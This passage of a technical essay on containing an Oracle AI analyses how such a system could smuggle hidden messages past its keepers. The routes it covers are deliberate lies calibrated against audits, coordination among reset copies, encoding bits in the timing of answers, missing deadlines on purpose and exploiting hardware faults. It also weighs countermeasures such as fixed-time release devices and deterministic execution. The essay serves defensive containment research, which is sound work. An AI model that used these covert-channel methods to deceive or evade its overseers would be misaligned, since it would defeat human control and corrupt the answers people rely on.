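Yampolskiy's safe questions do badly by this standard, because keepers who consider both answers about equally likely, as he required, have no reason to doubt either one. In his cancer example, the keepers need three years to test even one of the cures, and until then the Oracle can use the whole bit for its own purposes.

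### What a hidden message costs

If the true answer to a yes-or-no question is fixed, an Oracle can send a message of its own only by lying some of the time. About half of the true answers will match the message by chance, so sending 20 bits in 20 answers takes about ten lies, and sending 100 bits in 100 answers takes about fifty.

Keepers can take advantage of this by auditing, which means checking some of the answers by another method. Suppose they audit a tenth of the answers, chosen at random after the Oracle has replied, and an audit always exposes a lie. Each lie goes undetected with probability 0.9, so the probability that k lies all go undetected is 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.35 for ten lies and 0.005 for fifty. If the keepers audit half of the answers instead, the probability for ten lies falls to about one in a thousand.

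These figures are not a guarantee, because they assume a crude code, and an Oracle with a cleverer code could convey as much with fewer lies. Designers can calculate the most that a given number of lies could convey by counting the possible patterns. In 100 answers, there is one way to tell no lies and there are 100 ways to tell exactly one. An Oracle that lies at most once therefore has 101 possible patterns, which can convey at most 6.7 bits, whereas the crude code conveys about two bits per lie. With up to ten lies, the maximum is about 44 bits, compared with about 20 for the crude code.

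An audit of one answer in ten misses a single lie 90% of the time. Auditing at this rate therefore protects poorly against a message of a few bits, but much better against long messages, which require many lies even with the best encoding. Whether a few bits can do serious damage depends on what they are used to decide.

Each audit also takes as much work as answering the question without an Oracle, unless checking an answer is easier than finding it. If the audit is slow, the Oracle may finish sending its message before the keepers discover the first lie. To stop a message partway, the keepers have to finish each audit before they ask the next question, as Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend.

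Even an honest Oracle will sometimes be wrong. If the keepers expect errors in 2% of its answers, they will not shut it down over one mistake, and 20 lies in 1,000 answers would look like its normal performance. The keepers are in effect accepting either answer to some of their questions, and the Oracle chooses which ones. A stricter standard would leave less room for lies, but it might be one that no Oracle anyone knows how to build could meet.

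An easier check is to ask more questions than necessary and see whether the answers are consistent. Ulam also asked how many questions the guesser would need if the other player could lie once or twice. For one lie and a number up to a million, the answer is 25, which *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) credits to Pelc.

Fewer than 25 questions cannot guarantee that the guesser finds the number. With q questions, each number could produce q + 1 different patterns of answers, one with no lie and one for a lie at each of the q places. The guesser can be sure of the number only if no two numbers share a pattern, so a million times q + 1 must not exceed 2^q, the number of possible patterns. For 24 questions this would require 25 million patterns, and there are only about 16.8 million. For 25 it requires 26 million, and there are about 33.6 million. Pelc showed that 25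 questions are also enough, which is five more than the 20 needed when every answer is true.

The protection depends on knowing how many lies to expect. In the game, the player who answers does not have to settle on a number at the start, as long as some number still fits all but one of the answers. Similarly, an Oracle could give false answers that are consistent with one another, and no amount of cross-questioning would expose them, so its keepers also need evidence from outside the Oracle.

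### What a reset prevents

With Ord's reset, an Oracle cannot remember how much of a message it has already sent or how people reacted. If it also has no source of randomness, its answer depends only on the question, so keepers who ask the same question a hundred times get only one bit in total.

Asking a hundred different questions is riskier, because the table itself can contain a message, and identical copies may be able to coordinate without communicating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Christiano's post, argued that genies in separate bottles could find Schelling points, which are choices that stand out to everyone trying to match the others' choices. Nesov suggested thinking of all the genies as making a single decision that determines what each of them does. If he is right, a hundred reset copies with one bit each should worry the keepers about as much as one Oracle with a hundred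 bits.

Christiano at first thought his incentives would hold even if the genies could coordinate freely. About two years later, he conceded that they would not, after Wei Dai suggested that the genies might commit to cooperating before any of them knew which of them would lose by it.

The questions can also reveal some of what the reset erases from memory. In Christiano's search, a genie asked for a proof beginning with 1001 can infer that the search has already settled on 100. Keepers can leave dates and unrelated results out of their questions, but a search that narrows step by step inevitably reveals its progress. A reset works better when the questions are unrelated and the keepers write them all in advance.

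Reset copies can still be audited by checking their answers against the facts, but not by comparing the copies with each other, since identical copies tell the same lies. Häggström (2018) examined Ord's design in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* and concluded that an Oracle may in principle be able to smuggle out a dangerous message. He found it unclear whether one could do so in practice, which depends on how well it can conceal that its answers are dishonest.

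One reader of Christiano's post, jsteinhardt, suggested asking only questions that have unique answers. The keepers would then not need to know how well the copies can predict one another. If a program also checks every answer, even copies that coordinate perfectly can choose only whether to answer.

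## How can the moment of an answer carry information?

An Oracle whose keepers do not fix the moment of each answer has two choices to make: which word to send, and when to send it. Suppose it can reply at any of N moments that an observer can tell apart. Either word can go with any moment, so there are 2N possible replies, and a single reply can convey up to

log₂ 2N = 1 + log₂ N bits

The 1 is the bit that the keepers meant to allow, and log₂ N is the extra information in the timing.

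If an Oracle has one minute to answer, an observer whose clock shows whole seconds can distinguish 60 moments, so the yes-or-no answer and its timing can together convey up to 6.9 bits. If the clock shows milliseconds, there are 60,000 moments and the maximum is 16.9 bits.

The number of bits that timing can carry grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable moments. A clock a thousand times finer therefore adds only about ten bits, and halving the number of moments removes just one. Even with only two distinguishable moments, early and late, the timing can carry one bit, as much as the yes-or-no answer itself.

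An Oracle may not be able to use every moment. If it needs 40 seconds to find the answer, it can choose only among the last 20 seconds, so its timing can carry only 4.3 bits. If an honest Oracle takes longer on hard questions, its timing is a side channel that reveals something about the question.

### Signals of unequal length

Counting moments works for a single answer. Over a long series of answers, waiting has a cost, because an Oracle that delays one reply has less time for the next. Shannon solved this problem for the telegraph, where a dash takes longer to send than a dot. If the signals last t₁, t₂ and so on, in seconds, and the sender may put them in any order, the capacity C in bits per second is the solution of

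2^(−C·t₁) + 2^(−C·t₂) + … = 1

The equation comes from counting sequences. Let M(t) be the number of different sequences that fill exactly t seconds. Every sequence ends with one of the signals, so

M(t) = M(t − t₁) + M(t − t₂) + …

Over long times, M(t) grows like xᵗ for some number x. Substituting xᵗ for M(t) in this equation and dividing by xᵗ gives x^(−t₁) + x^(−t₂) + … = 1. Since the capacity C is log₂ x, replacing x with 2^C gives Shannon's condition.

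With signals of one and two seconds, the number of sequences that fill t seconds is M(t) = M(t − 1) + M(t − 2). For one to five seconds, this gives 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 sequences. These are the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor that approaches (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per second. In one minute the sender can choose among about 2.5 trillion sequences, which is about 41 bits.

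A sender that used the two signals equally often would take 1.5 seconds per bit, or send 0.67 bits per second. To reach 0.69 bits per second, it has to send the short signal about 62% of the time. Each signal then conveys slightly less than one bit but takes less time on average.

So far the signals differ only in length. If every reply also contains a "yes" or a "no", there are two replies of each length, and the condition becomes 2 × 2^(−C) + 2 × 2^(−2C) = 1, which gives C = 1.45 bits per second. If the keepers made every reply take exactly one second, the Oracle could convey only 1 bit per second. The option of answering late therefore lets it convey more information per second, even though it gives fewer answers when it uses that option.

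### From the telegraph to shared computers

Millen applied Shannon's method to computers in 1989. *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1992) describes his simplest model. A program sends a request to a shared machine. The reply takes two clock ticks if a secret process interferes and one if it doesn't. This matches the earlier case of one-second and two-second signals, so the capacity is 0.69 bits per tick.

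Gligor recommends Millen's method for systems that seek the highest Orange Book rating. The method also works for storage channels, because reading and writing take time. Gligor's guide applies it to two storage channels in a secure version of Unix and estimates about 48 bits per second for the first and 0.5 bits per second for the second. The first channel's operations took milliseconds, while some of the second's took seconds.

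A model with only two signals can badly understate how fast a timing channel can leak information. Mathur and Keefe analysed a database in which a reply took four units of time, or five if a secret process delayed it. They assumed that the two shortest signals would give the highest rate, which is 223 bits per second when a unit is one millisecond. Moskowitz and Miller re-examined the database in *Simple Timing Channels* (1994). If the secret process can delay the reply by any number of units, the limit rises to 465 bits per second.

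The higher figure comes from a general rule. Suppose the fastest reply takes a seconds and the sender can add delay in steps of d seconds. Any series of replies then consists of two kinds of event: waiting another d seconds, and delivering a reply, which takes a seconds. The capacity therefore cannot exceed that of a channel with just two signals, one lasting a seconds and the other d:

2^(−C·a) + 2^(−C·d) = 1

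The rule is useful for an Oracle with no deadline. Suppose it needs at least a minute for each question and can then wait any whole number of seconds before answering. With a = 60 and d = 1, the timing can convey at most 0.073 bits per second, or 4.4 bits per minute. If an observer can distinguish milliseconds, the limit is 12.7 bits per minute. The limit is finite even though the Oracle can wait indefinitely, because it sends nothing while it waits.

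### What noise does

In practice, other things also affect when an answer arrives, such as other programs on the machine and network traffic. Suppose they delay each answer by an unpredictable amount of up to ten seconds. The Oracle with one minute to answer can no longer use all 60 moments, because an answer that arrives at second 15 could have been sent at any time from second 5 to second 15. But it can restrict itself to six moments, ten seconds apart. The observer can then always tell which one it chose, so the timing still conveys log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

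The delay often has no upper limit, which makes some errors unavoidable. Moskowitz and Miller's 1992 paper added random delays of this kind to Millen's model. The receiver waits two ticks and reads a reply that arrives before then as 0 and anything else as 1. It always reads a 1 correctly, but it misreads a 0 as a 1 if the random delay exceeds one tick.

When the random delay averages one tick, the receiver misreads 37% of the zeros, and their formula gives a capacity of about 0.24 bits per tick instead of 0.69. When the delay averages ten ticks, the receiver misreads 90%, and the capacity falls to about 0.026. The capacity reaches zero only when the noise is infinite. A sender could make the two signals differ by more than one tick, which would reduce the errors but take longer.

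Uncontrolled noise from other programs is a poor basis for a safety claim. Gligor reports that other programs can reduce a channel's rate by as much as 75%, but not on every machine or at every hour. He therefore tells analysts to calculate the capacity as if only the sender and receiver were running. This precaution matters for an Oracle, which might wait to send until other programs are idle.

Experts have underestimated noisy channels before. T. H. Van Vleck, who worked on the early time-sharing system Multics, described making this mistake in a 1990 conference note, now on the website Multicians. In about 1976 he assured a colleague, Bob Mullen, that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later Mullen showed him two programs on a busy machine at MIT. One printed whatever Van Vleck typed into the other, a few seconds later and with an occasional wrong letter. The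 programs communicated only through delays, at about the speed of a teletype.

### Bits through queues

A more general theory of timing and noise starts from a queue. A server handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, and each takes a random time to handle. The messages are identical, so the sender can convey information only by choosing when each one joins the queue. The receiver sees only when each one leaves. The delay depends partly on chance and partly on how many earlier messages are still waiting.

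In *Bits through queues*, Anantharam and Verdú (1996) calculated how much information the timing of messages can carry through a queue. For a given average service time, the capacity is lowest when service times follow an exponential distribution, where the time already spent on a message doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. Even then, the capacity is 1/e nats, or about 0.53 bits, per average service time.

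Coleman, Kiyavash and Subramanian, in *An Alternative Proof of the Rate-Distortion Function of Poisson Processes*, restate the formula behind this figure. If the server can handle μ messages per second on average and the sender supplies λ per second, the capacity in bits per second is

C(λ) = λ log₂(μ/λ)

for λ less than μ. It is greatest when λ = μ/e. With an average service time of one second, the best rate is one message every 2.7 seconds. Each message then conveys 1.44 bits, which gives 0.53 bits per second. If the sender supplies 0.9 messages per second, the capacity falls to 0.14, because messages spend most of their time in line and their departures depend mainly on the server.

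For a given average service time, a sender can leak the least information when service times follow an exponential distribution. Engineers who know only the average therefore cannot assume that less than 0.53 bits per average service time will get through.

An Oracle's answers also carry information in their content. For this case, Aptel and Tchamkerten (2017), in *Bits Through Queues With Feedback*, quote Anantharam and Verdú's rule of choosing the answer rate λ that maximizes C(λ) + λC₀. C₀ is the information in the content of one message, which is one bit for a yes-or-no answer. With an average service time of one second, the best λ is 0.74 answers per second. The content of the answers then conveys 0.74 bits per second and their timing another 0.33, for a total of 1.06.

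A server that handles one such answer per second on average can convey more than one bit per second. An earlier conference paper, also called *Bits through queues* (1994), showed this and described the one-bit limit as the common belief. The sender can convey more information by supplying fewer answers, because a shorter queue preserves more of their timing.

Aptel and Tchamkerten also studied whether a sender can convey more information if it sees when its messages leave the queue. Anantharam and Verdú had proved that this feedback does not raise the channel's capacity when service times are exponential. It does raise the capacity for some other distributions, such as one where the service time is equally likely to be any value from zero to one second. An Oracle that can see when its answers are delivered may therefore be able to leak more information.

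Sundaresan and Verdú (2000), in *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels*, considered a server that adds delays to disrupt the signal. If service times are exponential and average one second, extra delays with the same average halve the capacity, to 0.27 bits per second. Extra delays averaging nine seconds reduce it to a tenth of the original. Only unlimited delays would stop the signal completely, and those would also delay the legitimate answers. The calculation assumes that the sender and receiver share a codebook hidden from the server.

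### What the receiver needs

These capacities are for an ideal receiver. To approach them, a real receiver needs a clock, a code shared with the sender and, if the channel is noisy, many uses of the channel.

The receiver's clock determines how many moments it can distinguish, and so the value of N. The receiver also needs a code that assigns a meaning to each moment. Without the code, an observer learns only that an answer took, say, 17 seconds. In Lampson's original problem, arranging a code was easy because the service's owner could build it into the program. An Oracle without an accomplice would have to rely on a receiver that can work out the code independently, most likely another copy of the same AI.

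Repeated use lets the sender apply error-correcting codes. Sundaresan and Verdú's receiver compares the observed times with every message in the codebook and picks the one that requires the least total service time. This takes only addition, subtraction and comparison, and works without information about how the service times vary. But the number of possible messages grows exponentially with the length of the transmission, and so does the computation required.

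An Oracle that answers one question and then shuts down cannot rely on repetition, so its keepers should count the possible replies instead of measuring bits per second. Gligor makes a similar point about transient channels, which transfer a fixed amount of data and then disappear. These channels can be dangerous if the amount is large, but ordinary capacity calculations do not cover them.

A person can distinguish far fewer delays than a machine can. Someone reading answers from a screen might tell apart perhaps four, from instant to slow, which would carry two bits per answer. The reader has no codebook for these delays, but they can influence her even if she isn't trying to decode them. For example, a long pause before a "yes" may make her doubt it.

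A program that logs each answer to the millisecond records far more. If the Oracle has a minute for each reply, a hundred entries can contain nearly 1,600 bits of timing information, enough for about 200 characters of text. As long as the log is kept, a person or a later copy of the Oracle can read the message, even if the logging program can't decode it. Keepers who record everything as a precaution may therefore be storing the signal they want to prevent.

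The receiver does not need permission to read the answers. Encryption hides the words of a message, but anyone who can watch the connection can still see when the message passes, whether it comes from an Oracle or an ordinary language-model service.

### Why officials accepted slow channels

The US Defense Department had to decide how much of this leakage to tolerate in computers that held military secrets. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the 1985 Orange Book, gave builders three figures:

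| Maximum rate of the covert channel | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | "High", and out of place in a computer that anyone calls secure |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should, where possible, be able to record the channel's use |

Officials did not require builders to remove every channel, because they thought doing so would be too burdensome. Many slow channels resulted from the basic design of shared computers, and slowing them further also slowed the machine for legitimate users. Recording a channel's use was less burdensome. It left the channel open but gave administrators a chance to notice and deal with a serious leak.

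Gligor points out several weaknesses in this compromise. The Orange Book required only that a system be able to record the use of storage channels, not that anyone do so. Some timing channels operate at too low a level of the machine to be recorded. Even a good record does not generally show what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the information first. The rules also treated each channel separately, although a sender can use several at once, so ten channels that each carry slightly less than one bit per second can together carry almost ten.

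Gligor also concedes that the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second are "not justified based on any specific policy", and gives two examples showing that the right limit depends on what might leak. The first is a system that processes up to 10,000 satellite images of farmland, each about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second is very fast by the Orange Book's standards, but in an hour it would leak at most 18 images, less than 0.2% of the total. He considers this threat negligible.

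In the second, the system generates 64-bit encryption keys that each stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to ignore under the Orange Book, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. To keep a key secret for all eight hours, the designer would have to limit the channel to about 0.002 bits per second.

An Oracle that answers once an hour is more like the second example. Its keepers intend to let out at most 24 bits a day, but a covert channel at the Orange Book's limit of one bit per second could carry 86,400 bits a day, 3,600 times as much.

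## Can deterministic timing close the channel, and what does it cost?

Limiting an Oracle to one bit per answer works only if the timing of the answer carries no information. But any program can delay its answer by doing extra work, so the keepers have to control when the answer is released. Deterministic timing does this by fixing the time of every output in advance. With only one possible release time, the timing conveys log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

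The device has to time each answer's release from a moment that the Oracle cannot influence, such as when the keepers submit the question. Adding a fixed delay after the Oracle finishes does not close the channel. If the device holds every answer for 60 seconds, an Oracle that takes either 10 or 20 seconds produces answers after 70 or 80 seconds, and an observer can tell these apart just as easily.

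The informal forum post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* appears to contain the earliest statement of this argument for AI, in the ten-minute rule for Christiano's filtered genie. Christiano later withdrew the incentive scheme but not the timing rule.

The rule needs a correction because the filter also has to check the proof. If the proof arrives in the last second, the filter has no time to check it, and a long proof could make the report late. A working version would stop accepting messages earlier, perhaps after nine minutes, and reject any proof too long to check in the remaining minute.

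Later academic papers came close to the same argument. *The AGI Containment Problem* calls for a container in which developers can treat everything the AI does as "pure, deterministic function calls", but gives no rule for when an answer should leave the container. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes "heavy containment", measures strict enough for a superintelligence and correspondingly expensive. One example is a small number of yes-or-no answers, securely shuffled before release. Shuffling would hide the order in which the Oracle produced the answers, but the whole batch could still come out early or late. The case for fixed timing in AI containment has remained mostly informal, and the detailed work comes from computer security.

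### An answer at exactly 120 seconds

Suppose the keepers put a separate release device between the Oracle and its display. When they submit a question, the device starts its own clock. It stores the Oracle's answer without any outward sign and displays it when the clock reaches exactly 120 seconds. An observer sees the same thing whether the Oracle finished in 5 seconds or 119.

The Oracle may have no answer when the time is up. If the display then stays blank, there are three possible outcomes, and the limit rises to 1.58 bits, as it does when an Oracle may also answer "undetermined". An Oracle could miss the deadline on purpose, and its keepers would find this hard to prove because some questions do take too long.

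Recent designs for monitoring AI systems have the same weakness. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that watches the data links of an AI computing cluster. The paper lists a "failure channel" among the channels expected to remain, in which the system ignores selected inputs and makes this look like a hardware or software fault. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, lists a similar "presence channel", in which an agent signals by whether it makes a request.

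The keepers can remove the third outcome by having the device count every miss as "no". It then displays only two words, and the limit is one bit again. The Oracle gains nothing by stalling, because it could have answered "no" directly. But some of the "no" answers will then be wrong.

Suppose the keepers ask 1,000 questions. The Oracle needs 10 seconds each for 940 of them, 80 seconds each for 50, and more than 120 seconds each for the other 10. It is always right when it finishes, and half of the true answers in each group are "yes". The table below compares five release rules. Under the first three, the display stays blank after a miss.

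| When the device shows the answer | Possible outcomes | Most that one reply can convey | Average wait | Result of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as it is ready, to the nearest second | 241 | 7.9 bits | 14.6 seconds | 10 unanswered |
| At the next half-minute mark | 9 | 3.2 bits | 33.9 seconds | 10 unanswered |
| At 120 seconds | 3 | 1.6 bits | 120 seconds | 10 unanswered |
| At 120 seconds, with misses counted as "no" | 2 | 1 bit | 120 seconds | 5 wrong |
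| At 20 seconds, with misses counted as "no" | 2 | 1 bit | 20 seconds | 30 wrong |

The 241 outcomes in the first row are two words at any of 120 moments, plus the blank.

Fixed release at 120 seconds makes people wait more than eight times as long as immediate release, although the Oracle finishes 94% of the questions within ten seconds. If the keepers ask one question at a time, they get 30 answers an hour instead of about 247. Moving the deadline to 20 seconds gives them 180 an hour, but six times as many wrong answers. All the wrong answers are "no", so the keepers can still rely on every "yes".

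The keepers must not adjust the deadline based on how long the Oracle has been taking. If they did, the Oracle could lengthen the deadline by working slowly, and anyone watching the display could see the change.

Using several machines would produce more answers per hour. With twelve machines and a new question every ten seconds, 360 answers would appear every hour, though each would still take 120 seconds. Each machine would be idle for about 88% of the time.

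Counting a miss as "no" suits some questions better than others. If the question is whether a proof or a counterexample exists, "no" is a natural way to report a search that ran out of time without finding one. If people will act on the answer, the default should be whichever word leads to the less harmful action. Keepers who already allow the answer "undetermined" can use it for a miss, which leaves three outcomes instead of four.

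The rule also hides breakdowns, since a dead machine appears to answer "no" to everything. To detect this, the device could count the misses and show the total after 1,000 answers. The total can take 1,001 values, so it adds at most ten bits to the whole series, whereas showing each miss as a blank could add up to 585 bits.

In their 2012 survey, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom describe "timed answers", a suggestion to limit how long the Oracle may run. This is easily confused with fixed release. An Oracle with a 120-second limit but no release device can still answer at any moment before then, so its timing can carry information. A release device, by contrast, could hold an answer for a day after one second of computation. Keepers can use both, for example by stopping the Oracle after 20 seconds and displaying its answer after 120.

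### Running a program without a clock

A release device controls what leaves the Oracle's machine, while another remedy, deterministic execution, controls how the program runs inside it. A program runs deterministically if its result depends only on its inputs, not on how fast any part of it runs.

Aviram, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds*, proposed this for cloud computing, where many customers' programs share the same machines. One program can leak information to another through the load it puts on a machine, as in Lampson's list. To detect the leak, the receiving program needs a steady reference clock and something whose speed the other program can change. Earlier defences tried to hide the changes in speed by dividing up the hardware or adding noise, which made it harder for cloud companies to share machines efficiently. Aviram and colleagues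 removed the reference clock instead.

A program can measure time even if its access to the computer's clock is blocked. It can run two threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time. One thread repeatedly adds one to a number while the other does a task, and the number then shows roughly how long the task took.

Their prototype operating system, Determinator, prevents this by giving every process its own memory. Processes exchange data only at points that the program determines. A parent process can wait for a particular child process to stop, but it cannot check which of its children stopped first, because the result would depend on their speeds.

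A gateway outside the cloud accepts jobs and returns the results. The only timing information that still leaks is the total time each job took. Aviram and colleagues suggested limiting this leak by returning results at fixed intervals, such as once a second or once a minute.

For an Oracle, the main problem is the total time it takes to answer. It can delay its answer without a clock by counting its own steps, and people outside can time the delay. Deterministic execution therefore doesn't stop an Oracle from signalling through timing. The forum post *Side-channels* argues that determinism can prevent a program from learning about the outside world, but accepts that timing information still travels outwards as far as the program's output does.

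Deterministic execution is still useful alongside a release device. It prevents other programs from signaling to the Oracle by slowing it down, and it lets the keepers reproduce a run exactly to investigate an answer. *The AGI Containment Problem* requires this reproducibility and allows randomness only from an explicit starting number. Otherwise an AI could get random numbers from race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

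Determinism also helps with missed deadlines. Another program can change what the keepers see by slowing the Oracle's machine. An answer that normally takes 119 seconds may then take 121, and the display shows "no" instead of "yes". Determinator lets a process limit how many instructions a child process may execute, and the keepers could limit the Oracle in the same way. Whether the Oracle finishes would then depend only on its program and inputs. The keepers would have to set the release time late enough for even a busy machine to execute all the permitted instructions.

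Homomorphic encryption, which Babcock and colleagues also list as heavy containment, has a similar effect. A computer running a program under this encryption cannot read the data, so it cannot detect whether the program has finished. Its operator can choose the number of steps beforehand and run all of them every time. But the computation is very slow, and the operator must roughly estimate how many steps the hardest question will require.

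The efficiency of deterministic execution depends on the work. Aviram and colleagues report that Determinator ran coarse-grained parallel tasks, which divide into large pieces that rarely exchange data, as efficiently as ordinary systems did. Since deterministic jobs cannot detect one another, a cloud company can fill idle machines with other customers' work, which would reduce the waste in the twelve-machine example. But the prototype had no permanent storage and could not run existing operating systems. Customers would also lose the detailed timing measurements that programmers use to make software faster, though Aviram and colleagues suggested that customers take those measurements on their own machines.

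Large AI systems use thousands of processors, and one commenter on *Side-channels* doubted that anyone could keep so many deterministic. The author replied that the processors can exchange data in a fixed order, although some then have to wait for others. He expected no noticeable loss of speed compared with the best current methods for large-scale training, but agreed that determinism is not the default.

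Several security designs combine deterministic execution with control over when output leaves the system. *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control* (2012) labels each process with whose information may have affected its data and whose may have affected its timing. Normally, reading a clock lets a process's timing affect its data. Deterministic execution prevents this, and a separate mechanism controls when messages leave. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) likewise gives programs a deterministic view of time and paces their output at the system's border.

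### Cheaper compromises

Commenting on Lampson's paper in 1975, Steven Lipner thought that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in *Confinement*, a set of course slides by Hook, 2007). Closing a timing channel on a shared computer would make every user wait as if each job were the slowest one. Lipner's judgement applies less to an Oracle that has its own machine and answers a few questions a day.

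A common compromise is to release results at regular intervals. If a gateway releases results once a minute, the result of a 50-second job comes out after one minute and that of a 70-second job after two. The observer learns the minute in which the job finished but not the exact second. For jobs of up to ten minutes, this reduces the timing information from 9.2 bits to 3.3.

*Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control* describes a queue for a steady stream of messages. Once per period, the queue releases one message, or nothing if it is empty. Each period therefore contains either a message or a gap, so the timing can convey at most one bit per period, or 1,440 bits a day with a one-minute period. Filling every gap with a dummy message that looks real would reduce the timing leak to zero, but people who read and use the messages will notice which ones are dummies.

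AgenticOS groups its agents' outside requests into fixed time windows, pads outputs to standard sizes, and limits how many requests an agent can make. Its designers aim to make covert channels slow enough to model and monitor, and do not expect to eliminate them.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) reports tests of a filter for messages that AI agents send. Rounding the sending times to a regular grid left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing the messages at a set pace closed it. The tests used 20 trials for each channel and measured only one way of encoding data in the intervals between messages, so they do not show that other ways would fail.

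Rounding sending times leaves some information in them. Suppose the filter rounds every sending time up to the next multiple of ten seconds, and an agent sends pairs of messages either two or eight seconds apart. If the first message falls at a random point in a ten-second interval, the second lands in the next interval 20% of the time when the gap is two seconds and 80% of the time when it is eight. An observer who sees only the rounded times still learns about 0.28 bits from each pair.

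Askarov, Zhang and Myers proposed a more flexible method, predictive mitigation, in 2010. The system predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at the predicted time. As long as the predictions hold, the timing reveals nothing new. When an output is late, the system switches to a slower schedule, and the observer learns nothing from the timing except when the switch happened.

In a simple version for an Oracle with a steady supply of questions, the keepers first expect an answer every ten seconds and double the interval after each miss, so at most 13 misses fit into a day. A day has at most 8,640 release times, so identifying each missed one takes at most about 13.1 bits. The timing can therefore convey at most about 170 bits in a day. If the interval stayed at ten seconds no matter how many deadlines the Oracle chose to miss, the maximum would be 8,640 bits.

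The advantage grows with time. Over a year there can be at most 21 misses, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 450 bits, less than three times the one-day limit of 170. The limit grows with the square of the logarithm of the running time. However, 170 bits is still enough for two of Gligor's 64-bit keys. The slower schedule also remains in place, so after three hard questions the keepers get one answer every 80 seconds, even if all the later questions are easy. If they return to the faster schedule, the Oracle gets another set of misses.

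Another compromise, fuzzy time, makes clocks less precise. The VAX security kernel, which ran several isolated operating systems on one machine, added random variation to the times that programs could observe. This made small delays harder to measure without making anyone wait for a fixed deadline.

This kind of noise works best against a receiver who can take only a few measurements. If the random variation is typically ten milliseconds, a single reading will not reveal a delay of one millisecond. Averaging 1,600 readings reduces the typical error to a quarter of a millisecond, which is small enough to detect the delay most of the time. Programs on a shared computer can take that many readings in seconds. If an Oracle answers once an hour, an observer would need more than two months, but the Oracle could use longer delays, which take fewer readings to detect.

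Time protection aims for a stronger guarantee, in which the operating system prevents one program from affecting the timing that another can observe. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) considers how to prove this for seL4, a small operating-system kernel designed for mathematical proof. One of its cases closely resembles an Oracle. A trusted component encrypts secret data and sends the result to a less trusted program. That program is allowed to read the encrypted message, but the time the encryption took could reveal something about the secret.

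In this case, the system has to deliver the message at a predetermined time. The operating system can enforce that time but cannot choose it, so the designer has to set it based on the longest the encryption could take (its worst-case execution time). An earlier proposal lets the receiver run only after the sender has used a minimum amount of time. This hides the differences between jobs that finish before the minimum, but a job that runs longer still delivers its message visibly late.

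Engineers can often calculate a worst-case running time for encryption because the program is short and does the same kind of work every time. Nobody can do this for an Oracle that answers open-ended questions, because its keepers do not know in advance how much work an answer requires. They have to limit the Oracle's work and accept that it will sometimes miss its deadline. Any proof about timing would then also have to cover what the release device does when that happens.

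### What the keepers have to trust

Fixed release improves security by shifting most of the trust from the Oracle to a release device simple enough for engineers to check completely. The device needs its own clock and memory, and it should take the same time to display either word. The Oracle can send its answer over a single wire, with a high voltage for "yes" and a low one for "no", and the device reads the wire once, at the deadline. If the wire stays low unless the Oracle raises it, a missed deadline counts as "no".

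Christiano's filter would be harder to trust because it has to read and check up to ten million bits from a hostile genie, and a mistake in the checking program might let the genie alter the report or its timing. A designer could reduce this risk by putting the checker and the single-wire device on separate machines. The worst a compromised checker could then do through the wire is send the wrong bit.

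Delaying the displayed answer hides when the Oracle finishes only if the keepers can't see that time elsewhere. A progress bar or processor-load graph would reveal it, and so would billing by the second. Starting the next question as soon as the Oracle's machine is free would also reveal it to anyone outside who can see when the question goes in. The keepers should therefore set the billed time and the next question's start time in advance as well.

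Deterministic execution requires more trust in hardware, because the processor has to behave exactly as specified. Commenters on *Side-channels* disagreed about how far anyone can rely on this. One pointed out that even correct arithmetic reveals something about the machine. Computers round fractions, so the order of an addition can change the result. In the standard 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If eight processors each add up part of a list, the program may be able to tell from the rounding errors how the work was divided, even though the result is the same every time and contains no timing information.

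Hardware faults are a more serious objection, because they make the result depend on something other than the inputs. *Side-channels* cites a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory errors per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. It estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took one to three million device-hours. At those rates, the expected number of errors in the whole training run is between 0.0002 and 0.06. An error caused by a cosmic ray would also carry no useful information about the world.

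This calculation covers only accidental errors, so it does not limit what an untrusted AI could do with faulty memory. A program can sometimes cause errors deliberately. *The AGI Containment Problem* mentions RowHammer, a hardware weakness in which certain patterns of memory use corrupt nearby data. Researchers have exploited it from inside a JavaScript interpreter, which is supposed to keep programs away from the hardware. A commenter on *Side-channels* suggested that a program might use the effect as a crude timer, though he was not confident it would work.

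Such faults threaten deterministic execution much more than fixed release. An Oracle that corrupts its machine's memory might discover the time or change its answer, but it cannot reach the memory of a separate device through a wire that carries one bit. If the device works correctly and counts every missed deadline as "no", someone who sees only its display learns at most one bit per question, however the Oracle's hardware behaves. This limit does not hold for someone who can also hear the Oracle's fan or measure its power supply.

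## Which channels remain once the answer and its timing are fixed?

A release device controls which of two words appears and when, but the Oracle's machine also draws power, gives off heat, sound and radio waves, and sometimes crashes. All of these can vary with what the Oracle computes. An effect becomes a channel only if a person or another program can observe it, so designers can either make the effect constant or keep observers away from it.

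### What a working computer gives off

Lampson's load channel depends on programs sharing a processor, memory and caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data. Giving the Oracle its own machine removes the channel. If programs have to share a machine, the operating system can divide the cache between them or empty it whenever it switches from one program to another, though this slows the programs somewhat.

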